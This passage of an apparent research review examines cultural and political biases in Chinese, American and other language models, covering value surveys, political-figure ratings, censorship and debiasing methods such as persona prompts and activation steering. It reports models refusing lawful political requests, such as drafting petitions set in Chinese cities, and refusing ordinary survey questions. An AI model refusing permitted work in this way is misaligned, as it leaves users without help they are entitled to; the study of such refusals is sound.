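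This is a narrow test. The most recent wave of the survey did not include Poland, so Slovakia stands in for it. Qwen was by far the smallest model, with about a third as many parameters as the others. The paper's account of Gemma is also inconsistent. It reports that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, while Chinese respondents averaged 2.8. The distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two averages, so constant answers of 7 would put it near 0.47 rather than the reported 0.199.

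The researchers then tried to correct the worst mismatches by fine-tuning two of the models. They took the five personas each model matched worst and trained it on those groups' most common answers to other, non-religious survey questions. Bielik's five were all American, and its distance from them on the question about God fell by 17 per cent. But it had learned to give higher answers for nearly everyone, so its distance from Chinese personas rose by 50 per cent, and its five worst matches were now all older Chinese people.

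Qwen was trained on five Chinese personas, but its match with four of them and with most other Chinese personas got worse, while its match with American personas improved. A developer who checked only the average change across the untrained personas would have missed both side effects, because gains in one country partly cancelled losses in another.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the studies compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare models with people from each country, so their findings can differ without either being wrong. Suppose Americans average 8 on a question and Chinese people average 3, while American models average 8 and Chinese models average 7. The Chinese models lean in the Chinese direction relative to the American models, but they are still much closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The results of Negru and colleagues and Haslett and colleagues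 could be compatible for this reason, since Haslett and colleagues also found a small effect of a model's country of origin on one questionnaire.

The choice of questions also matters, because the effect of a model's origin can reverse between topics. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares DeepSeek with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok on moral dilemmas in Mandarin. DeepSeek rated the behaviour in dilemmas about institutions less acceptable than the Western models did (an average of 2.36 against 2.84), but rated the behaviour in dilemmas between individuals more acceptable (2.12 against 1.79). An overall average would have hidden both differences. The paper tentatively attributes them to moderation of particular topics in DeepSeek's Mandarin training rather than to a general set of Chinese values. In a second experiment, the difference on institutions appeared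 again, but the difference on dilemmas between individuals mostly disappeared.

The studies also use different standards for what counts as Chinese. The answers of thirty students, the answers of 2,808 survey respondents and Hofstede's national scores may differ, so a model can match one and not the others.

### How much the wording changes the answers

All of this assumes that a model has fairly stable answers to measure. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested the assumption with 12 models and ten survey questions. They varied the instructions before each question, using a neutral, friendly or combative tone and small changes such as "an average person" or "a typical individual". For each model and question, they calculated

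noise-to-signal ratio = (σ<sub>seed</sub> + σ<sub>prompt</sub>) / σ<sub>culture</sub>

where σ<sub>seed</sub> is the spread of a model's answers when the prompt stays the same, σ<sub>prompt</sub> is the spread across wordings, and σ<sub>culture</sub> is the spread between the average answers of different models. Spreads of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0 would give a ratio of 1.2, which means that the noise exceeds the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 per cent.

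Adding the two kinds of noise is strict. If they are independent, they are usually combined as √(0.3² + 0.9²), or about 0.95, and the same case would pass. The ratio can also be high because the models agree, which makes σ<sub>culture</sub> small. A high ratio is therefore a reason to doubt differences between models, but not a lean they all share.

Nguyen and Ahmad placed language models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their survey answers. One axis runs from survival values to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation, and the other runs from traditional to secular values. All ten models that they could place, including four Chinese ones, landed on the self-expression side, as GPT models had in an earlier study.

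The models' exact positions were much less informative. A change of tone alone moved the French model Mistral by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. The largest of three versions of Qwen 2.5 landed less than 1 unit from GPT-4o but more than 4 units from both smaller versions. The researchers could not place Llama 3.1 because it refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, or AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, because it refused to answer questions about national pride.

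They asked everything in English. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) also varied the language, and asked for advice instead of ratings. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether a newly married woman should give up her career because her husband's family expects it. Other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

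When the user named their country, writing in its main language rather than English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice showed no reliable change. So using a local language does not consistently bring out local values, although differences this small may not matter to a user. The study included no Chinese model.

The study also reports that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would predict, and that Japan was the only country where it was less individualist than predicted. This comparison seems unreliable because the benchmark takes attitudes to divorce from question 45 of the World Values Survey, but the divorce question in that wave is number 185, the one Haslett and colleagues used. The language result doesn't depend on the benchmark, because it comes from comparing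 a model's advice with the same model's advice in English.

A model's answers also depend on the task it is given. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has cooler people or is more democratic. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In 37 per cent of comparisons between two tasks, the model's choices changed significantly. When the researchers kept the task the same and only rephrased the prompts, which they tested on one model, its choices changed in 10 per cent of comparisons.

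All five models favoured richer countries more than usual when asked the question on its own, and poorer countries more than usual when writing a video script. Surveys also present each question on its own, so their results may not predict what a model will write in an essay or a post. On matters of taste, the French Mistral, the Chinese Qwen and the American Claude all leaned towards poorer countries, so the direction didn't follow the developer's country. However, the models were choosing between countries, not answering questions about moral values, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison by Haslett and colleagues across different tasks.

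### Newer models

Published tests lag behind the models in use. The newest models in the comparison of 20 date from mid-2025. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 World Values Survey questions. Only one of the four, a version of Qwen3, is Chinese, so the study can't separate the effect of a model's country from that of its company. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), published in November, includes GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both queried between January and April.

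That study also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, because its method needs the probability of each possible next word. Many people now use models that reason before they answer, and reasoning could change the models' answers to moral questions. None of the studies described here tested the leading models of late 2026, so the finding of a shared lean towards American answers applies to earlier models.

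### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why Chinese models would give American-like answers, but they haven't tested any of them directly. Developers don't publish enough about their training data for such tests, and Haslett and colleagues call their own explanations speculation.

One possible explanation is the amount of English in the training data. About half the text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is in English, and developers in every country need as much text as they can get. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that this is a sufficient explanation. Qwen learned from a lot of Chinese text, yet its answers still fell on the self-expression side. When they filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, the model's position was near East Asia and Eastern Europe rather than near any Arab country. But AceGPT's developers added the Arabic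 text after the model's original pretraining, so its position is weak evidence of what pretraining on mostly Arabic text would do.

Distillation could also spread values between countries. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of GPT models, and DeepSeek has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Distillation might explain why a Chinese model resembles American ones, but not why the American models answered as they did.

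Harmlessness training is the explanation that best fits the care result. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the care statements are about not hurting people. If Chinese and American companies both train their models this way, the models should all rate care highly, as they did. Harmlessness training could also explain why the models reject corporal punishment, but it is less clear why it would make them more accepting of casual sex.

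Human raters may also play a part. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that raters consider a positive answer about God safer than a dismissive one, which would push Qwen away from the secular answers common in China, but they didn't test a version of Qwen from before post-training. Negru and colleagues also suspect post-training, because they think developers are unlikely to have deliberately manipulated so much web text. However, pretraining data can have a regional slant without anyone intending it.

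Giving the same survey to the base and chat versions of each model would help to distinguish between these explanations. If only the chat versions gave high care ratings, that would suggest post-training was the cause. Bladon and Bent compared base and chat versions on which countries they favour, and found that Qwen favoured China only after post-training. Post-training needn't also have moved Qwen's answers about sex and punishment closer to Chinese views, since a model can favour China in a dispute without giving the answers most Chinese people would give to moral questions.

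## How models from different regions judge political figures

Chinese and American models gave similar answers to moral surveys, but a model's origin is easier to see in what it writes about politicians and activists. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Six of the models were American, four Chinese, three Russian and two from Arab countries. The other four came from France, Germany and Israel.

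### Asking for a description instead of an opinion

If researchers ask a chatbot directly what it thinks of a politician, it may refuse, or its answer may depend on how they word the question. Buyl and colleagues therefore used two steps. They first asked the model for a description, as an ordinary user might, with a prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", the American contractor who leaked intelligence secrets. They then opened a new conversation with the same model, showed it the description as something "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model chose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted into scores from 0 to 1.

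The model never has to state its own opinion, but any description involves choices, such as whether to begin with the charges against Snowden or with the surveillance he revealed. In trials, models often refused to evaluate a person morally, but they refused less often when the rating took place in a new conversation.

Not every model supports all six languages, so the researchers tested 77 combinations of model and language. They collected 307,307 responses in November and December 2024. They then removed refusals, descriptions that didn't match the person's Wikipedia page, unclear ratings, and responses about people whom too few models could describe, leaving 257,417 responses.

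To find patterns across thousands of people, the researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union. They adapted the list from the Manifesto Project, which codes political parties' programmes. They then averaged the scores for each tag within each group of models.

Some groups of models rate everybody generously, and everybody rates some kinds of people highly. To remove both effects, the researchers subtracted each tag's average across groups and then each group's average across tags. This invented example has two groups and two tags:

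| Group of models | Raw score, human rights supporters | Raw score, nationalisation supporters | Relative score, human rights supporters | Relative score, nationalisation supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.025 | +0.025 |

The method tests for the same kind of pattern as the crossover test for face recognition, because it cancels out a group's overall generosity and a figure's overall popularity. But it can mislead. In the example, both groups give human rights supporters 0.80, and group A appears to favour them only because it gives supporters of nationalisation less. A relative score therefore shows whom a group favours compared with other people, and a negative score doesn't mean that the group dislikes anyone.

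### Differences by region and by language

Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups, and relatively critical of supporters of Marxism and nationalisation. Chinese models were particularly critical of China's opponents. Russian models were relatively favourable to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union.

The models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, giving relatively low scores to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. But there were only two, and both were small compared with the leading American and Chinese models.

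Buyl and colleagues also compared scores for individuals, using Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much more favourably were mostly Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

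That comparison changes the developer's country and the prompt language together, and language has a strong effect by itself. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), compared English and Chinese prompts across all its models, wherever the developers were based. The models rated Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong newspaper publisher and critic of Beijing, more favourably in English, and the Chinese leaders Deng Xiaoping and Li Peng more favourably in Chinese.

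The regional averages in the 2026 version mix the effect of a model's region with the effect of the language it answers in. The Russian model YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so half its descriptions were in Russian, compared with a sixth of Claude's. The earlier version separates these effects better because every model answered in English. Western models still rated China's critics more favourably than non-Western models did, while non-Western models gave higher ratings to critics of the European Union and supporters of centralised government.

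A model's origin therefore seems to matter even when the language is the same. But that test included only five non-Western entries, from three companies, and two of them were the same model from the United Arab Emirates, with and without its standing instructions.

The lists of individuals also include some odd results. English prompts produced relatively favourable ratings for Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, and Erich Mielke, who ran East Germany's secret police. When researchers compare ratings of thousands of people and print only the largest differences, some of those differences will be due to chance, so the averages for whole tags are more reliable.

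The differences may also be modest. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter because so many people use these models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

### Differences between companies in the same country

Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with inclusion, equality and the environment. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Meta's models resembled Google's, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled xAI's.

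The method could exaggerate how much Claude and GPT-4o resemble Grok, because Buyl and colleagues compared each company's models with all the other American ones. If Gemini and Meta's two models rate environmentalists very highly, each of the remaining models will appear to rate environmentalists low by comparison.

The Chinese models also differed from each other. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was relatively favourable to people associated with central planning and to supporters of China and Russia. Alibaba's Qwen leaned more towards the United States and Europe. The researchers suggest that Baidu builds mainly for the Chinese market, whereas Alibaba wants Qwen to compete internationally.

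In Bladon and Bent's experiment, by contrast, Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly favoured China in disputes between countries. It favoured China over the United States by 4.34 log-odds, or about 77 to 1, but over Indonesia by only 0.78, or about 2 to 1. Bladon and Bent tested a much smaller version of Qwen, prompted it in English and forced it to choose between two countries. Buyl and colleagues compared the larger version with other Chinese models in Chinese. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, so neither result is enough to show that Qwen is the most or the least pro-Chinese model.

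### Why origin might matter more for politics

Chinese companies have a legal reason to control what their models write about the Chinese state, whereas developers have little reason to train a model to take a national position on divorce. Article 4 of the Chinese central government's 2023 measures requires generative AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and it covers users as well as providers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rules as requiring providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan's sovereignty, reports that a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 provisions already required companies to filter online content and penalised those that didn't.

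If these rules affect the models, Chinese models should differ from others most on politically sensitive questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found this pattern using 145 political questions. Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, but it should have stayed about the same if Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious about everything. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country made a bigger difference than the language.

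Government policy is a less convincing explanation for the other regional differences. The Chinese rules can't explain why models from Arab countries gave relatively low scores to people associated with equality. Training text could produce that pattern without government involvement.

### The same request about Beijing and Washington

Liu and colleagues tested for political restrictions by changing the place named in a request. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as drafting a statement about a policy or organising a petition. Each request came in three versions, set in Chinese cities such as Beijing, American cities such as Washington, or invented ones. Only the place and the word for the government differed between versions.

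Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They treated the American and invented cities about equally, so naming a foreign country or a real place can't explain the difference. General caution about political organising can't explain it either, because a cautious model should refuse all three versions.

The models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. This similarity suggests that the refusals reflect a specifically Chinese idea of what is dangerous, although the models also refused some plain criticism.

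The comparison between countries was less conclusive. Four Chinese and four American models received requests for help with abuses of power, such as rigging an election, along with equally harmful nonpolitical requests. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But there are 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them would produce a difference at least as large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference was −0.9 points.

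This is consistent with Pan and Xu, since a request to rig an election is harmful anywhere and American developers also train their models to refuse it. But it means counting refusals can hide the pattern that appears when the city changes.

### Refusals and silent omissions

A model can also leave out the awkward part of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined refusals and omissions in 156,486 descriptions of 2,371 political figures, mostly from Buyl and colleagues' collection. About 3.3 per cent were refusals.

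| Model | Developer's country | Refused most often about people from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Qwen | China | China |
| GigaChat, YandexGPT | Russia | Russia |
| Gemini with its default filters | United States | The United States and other developed countries |

DeepSeek declined to describe Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Many of the other models, including Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, showed no clear pattern tied to their developer's home region.

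Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model described a person without mentioning a fact that at least 80 per cent of the models included, such as an accusation of war crimes. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out more than most models did, so a test of refusals alone would have made it look unrestricted.

The evidence on omissions is limited, however. For accusations and praise related to crimes, the models agreed well enough for omissions to be measured on only 9 of the 57 Chinese figures, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models used to set the standard for omissions were Western. Wenxiaoyan and Claude both had high omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers, which leave more out whatever the reason.

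The form of a refusal can hint at its source. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese and describes cases where the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Such an error suggests a separate filter around the model, which the company could remove without retraining the model. A refusal in the model's own words more likely comes from training.

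Developers in other countries who build on Chinese models could take on those models' restrictions without being subject to Chinese law. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which R1's restrictions carried over to models trained on its answers. Liu and colleagues also found the extra caution about China among models that anyone can download, where the company's online filters don't apply.

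### Western filters and government pressure

American companies use some of the same methods. In the study by Noels and colleagues, only DeepSeek and Gemini returned error messages instead of answers, and Gemini returned them much more often when its default filters were on. Google may be trying to avoid mistakes about living politicians rather than to protect a government, but the user still gets no answer.

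OpenAI's models have sensitive areas too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) lists politics and government as the main category for GPT-5, and topics sensitive in China as the main category for DeepSeek. OpenAI's separate moderation tool also flagged the Chinese topics most often, usually for "violence". These topics included purges and a peasant rebellion, so the tool may have reacted to violent content rather than criticism of China. A refusal on a Chinese topic therefore doesn't by itself show that Chinese policy caused it.

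Chinese censorship can affect Western models too. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when researchers wrote in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, but not in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The models most likely picked this up from their training text, since censors have removed some topics from mainland websites.

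The US government has also put pressure on developers through a July 2025 executive order on "preventing woke AI", which calls for the models that federal agencies buy to be free from "top-down ideological bias". Social Science Space's *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (2025) points out that the order contradicts itself, because it calls for neutrality but names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a biased ideology, which dictates how models should treat a disputed political subject.

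Both governments have tried to influence political content, but a company can ignore the American order if it doesn't want federal customers. A company that sells the same model to everyone might still change it for all its customers in order to comply. The order can't explain the differences between Gemini and Grok in the study by Buyl and colleagues, who collected their data more than six months before it was issued.

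### Whose ideology the scores measure

Buyl and colleagues included only people famous enough to have Wikipedia pages in all six languages, so their sample overrepresents Westerners, especially Americans, and underrepresents Africans. This could distort the results for whole tags. For example, if most of the human rights supporters in the sample are Western, a model that simply favours Westerners will appear to favour human rights.

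Another problem is that each model rated its own descriptions. Two models could write the same sentence about a dissident's conviction and score it differently, because one reads it as criticism of the dissident and the other as criticism of the court. The researchers decided against using one model to score everything because its politics would have influenced every result. Having all 19 models rate every description could have separated differences in writing from differences in rating, but would have required up to 19 times as many ratings.

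GPT-4's tags could also reflect an American vantage point, particularly on questions such as who counts as a supporter of peace. The researchers did not check the tags systematically. Every model's scores use the same tags, so bad tagging can't by itself create a difference between Chinese and American models. It can, however, affect what that difference appears to be about.

The study may understate the influence of policy because the researchers removed refusals before calculating the scores. The scores therefore leave out the strictest restrictions, which stop a model from describing a figure at all. For example, DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Liu Xiaobo doesn't lower its rating of dissidents.

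The claim that models reflect "the ideology of their creators" goes further than the evidence. Nobody surveyed the engineers or executives, so the study links the models' descriptions to companies and regions rather than to anyone's beliefs. A Chinese engineer may train a model to avoid Liu Xiaobo because the law requires it, while privately admiring him. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't show that regulation caused the refusals. Researchers could test the role of law more directly by comparing versions of one model that a company offers inside and outside China, or versions from before and after a new rule.

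## Attempts to widen a model's cultural range

Researchers have tried to make language models less Western by default at every stage, from the wording of a prompt to the choice of pretraining text. Each attempt also gives some evidence of where a model's vantage point comes from. If adding one sentence to a prompt is enough to get answers typical of Jordan, the model must already have learned something about Jordanian views but not used it by default. If only new pretraining text works, the model probably lacked that knowledge.

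### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest remedy is a persona prompt. Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) on five OpenAI models, adding the newest, GPT-4o, in a 2024 version. They asked each model ten survey questions on subjects such as happiness, trust, God and abortion. The model answered first as "an average human being", and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

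They placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces the ten answers to two coordinates. Researchers first standardise the answers, so that a question with ten options doesn't count for more than one with three. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find two weighted sums of the answers (PC1 and PC2) that together keep as much of the variation as possible. PC1 gives the map's survival–self-expression axis and PC2 its traditional–secular axis. A final step rescales them:

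*x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

*y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The distance between a model and a country is the length of the straight line between their points. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6 |
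| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0 |

Naming the country reduced the average distance by more than a third for the three newest models, but by only 12 to 16 per cent for the two older ones.

The effect of naming a country in the prompt varied greatly. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and its distance from Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. A company that added the user's country to every prompt would therefore serve Jordanians better and Finns worse. Some losses were likely, because a model that starts close to a country has little room to improve. But GPT-4o's answers must have moved by at least 2.2 units when the prompt named Finland, so the model may exaggerate whatever it associates with a nationality.

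Individual positions on the map are also imprecise. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, a change of tone alone could move a model by 2.4 units, compared with a distance of about 3 units between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for every model except GPT-3. Their overall improvement is also averaged over 107 places, which makes it more reliable than the figure for any one country. But because the map reduces ten answers to two numbers, a model can land on the right point even when its answers are wrong. Haslett and colleagues compared answers question by question and found that telling a model it was Chinese closed only about a quarter of the gap between its fit to Americans and its fit to Chinese people.

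Prompts can also change advice. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes a test in which models judged whether a friend was depressed. When prompted in English rather than Chinese, they gave more severe assessments and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Naming a culture seemed to change the assessments too, but the effect depended on the model.

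### Letting software write the prompt

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models that anyone can download, then tried to improve on the hand-written prompt. In their method, a language model proposes new instructions. Software tries each instruction on a set of countries, measures the distance on the map, and keeps whatever works best. The researchers tuned the instructions on four-fifths of the countries and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every country had been in the test group.

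| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt was better for four of the five models, but the plain sentence "You are a citizen of [country]" worked best for Llama 3.3. These results come from the better of two optimisers, using a large model to propose the instructions. When a very small model proposed them, the same optimiser's prompts did worse than the hand-written prompt on three of the five models.

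Eren and colleagues tested the instructions on countries that the software hadn't used to tune them, but they used the same ten questions for tuning and scoring. The software may therefore have found a good way to answer those ten questions rather than a general way to represent a country. They acknowledge that a shorter distance on the map doesn't guarantee suitable behaviour in a long conversation. All five models also come from American companies, so the results don't show whether Chinese models respond to prompts the same way.

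### When the user doesn't name a country

Most users don't state their nationality, but they often reveal it indirectly. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models use such clues. They generated 4,992 conversations with users from ten countries, each ending in a question about a picture. For example, a user might mention buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac and then ask what temperature a picture shows. A helpful answer would be 40 °C for this user and 104 °F for an American.

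When the researchers asked directly where the user came from, the best model in each family was right about 80 per cent of the time after one clue and nearly always after two. The same models used the local unit much less often. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, although smaller models still had trouble. The models could evidently identify both where the user lived and which units people use there, but they often failed to connect the two. But the choice of unit has a right answer, so the same instruction might not work as well for values.

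The models' defaults also didn't come from a single country. With no conversation as context, a large version of Qwen predicted that the user was American 94 per cent of the time. The models mostly gave prices in dollars but measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use.

Miao and colleagues also tested words with no exact meaning, such as whether 6 pm counts as afternoon or evening. They compared each model's answers before and after the user added "I am from" a particular country. If few answers changed, the model's default was probably already close to what it associated with that country. Qwen changed about 2 of 132 answers for a Chinese user and 5 for an American, while Google's Gemini changed about 15 for a Chinese user and 9 for an American. This is the pattern we would expect if a developer's origin shaped its model's defaults, but the differences are only a few answers.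 Google's other model, Gemma, also changed fewer answers for a Chinese user (about 10) than for an American (about 13), as Qwen did.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Activation steering is a way to push a language model's answers in a chosen direction without retraining it. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers steer the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to these activations.

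Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to steer the cultural values of small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They thought direct survey questions produce too many refusals and neutral answers, so they turned the ten questions behind the cultural map into 600 dilemmas with two options each. The question about religion, for example, became a dilemma about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They measured the probability each model assigned to each option instead of having it write an answer.

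To find the steering direction, the researchers ran the model on half of the dilemmas, once with the secular option attached and once with the traditional one. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences. They then added this average, **v**, to the model's activations **h** while it answered the other dilemmas:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

A positive α makes the answers more secular, and a negative α makes them more traditional. The researchers used the same method to find a second direction for survival and self-expression values.

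Steering each of the three models along one axis also moved it along the other. For every unit of movement along the intended axis, Llama moved 0.72 units along the other, Gemma 0.77 and Qwen 0.81. A developer who steered a model toward more traditional answers about religion and authority would also get answers closer to survival values, which include less trust in other people and less acceptance of homosexuality.

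This isn't necessarily a flaw. The two axes also correlate in people, at 0.47 across countries, so a model that has learned about real societies should associate them to some extent. But the association is only a tendency, and a developer would struggle to steer a model towards a country whose people are both religious and tolerant.

Combining steering with a prompt brought the models closer, on average, to the four target countries (Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam) than either did alone. It also reduced Llama's unwanted movement from 0.72 to 0.53. However, the prompt contained a profile built from each country's typical survey answers, and the researchers measured success by how close the models came to that country's survey results, so the models could do well partly by applying answers the prompt had given them.

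The combination also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, by about 3 percentage points for Qwen, 7 to 8 for Gemma and less than 2 for Llama. The full profile made Llama refuse more ordinary survey questions, 30 per cent compared with 10 per cent when a short prompt named the country.

### How post-training changed whose opinions models match

Prompts and steering both work against a default the developer has already set. In the early 2020s, researchers compared models before and after post-training to see how post-training had changed that default.

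Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in 60 demographic groups who had chosen it. Their score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, the measure that Czolgowski and Iyasele also used, so a perfect match scores 1. These are some results for an OpenAI base model and a later one trained with human feedback:

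| Group of Americans | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model matched poorer people better than richer ones, and the later model did the reverse. But the later model matched all four groups less well than the base model did. It moved towards liberal and wealthy people only in that its match with them fell less. The matches got worse partly because the later model usually put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer, whereas people in any group disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, higher than his rating among actual Democrats.

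The shift fits what OpenAI had published about the raters for a related model, who were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. Almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI may have used different raters for the models they tested. Human feedback also doesn't always have this effect, since AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models.

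Persona prompts, which told the models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, moved most models' answers somewhat closer to that group's. But the improvement was about the same for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) followed nine Llama 2 and Mistral models through post-training and compared their answers to 245 questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's base model matched Americans 0.3 points better than it matched Jordanians, and its chat version 4.5 points better. For Chinese people, the gap grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model matched Nigerians 2.5 points better than it matched Americans, but the chat version matched Nigerians 3.5 points worse than Americans. The gaps for Germans and Australians hardly changed, so the models seem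 to have moved towards Western opinion, not just American opinion.

Llama 2 Chat was the only one of the four chat models in the study trained on people's preferences. The other three were trained on GPT-4's ratings of answers. Two of those three used a base model from the French company Mistral, so an American model's ratings helped shape models that started in France. Ryan and colleagues studied finished models, so they couldn't tell whether the ratings, the example answers or something else had caused the shift.

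After post-training, models also handled some varieties of English better than others. In one test, a model read a conversation from a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. Before post-training, Mistral's model got about 8 per cent right whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. After it was trained on example answers, its accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Because the base model scored so low, it could hardly have shown a gap, and post-training may have revealed a difference that was already there.

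Small amounts of varied data seemed to help. The developers of Tülu, another of the chat models, meant to build an English assistant, but about 13 per cent of its training examples were in other languages. Its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages the researchers tested.

Ryan and colleagues also found a limit to what ratings can change. They had a reward model score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of 21 countries closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 poll (correlation 0.93). But the chat model trained on its scores still ranked countries much as its base model did, probably because such questions seldom came up in training.

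### More raters, and more varied answers to rate

If post-training favours the people who rate the answers, one remedy is to recruit raters from more places. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, often about their values or about something controversial where they lived. They scored answers from up to four of 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile of the participant. Everyone wrote in English, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

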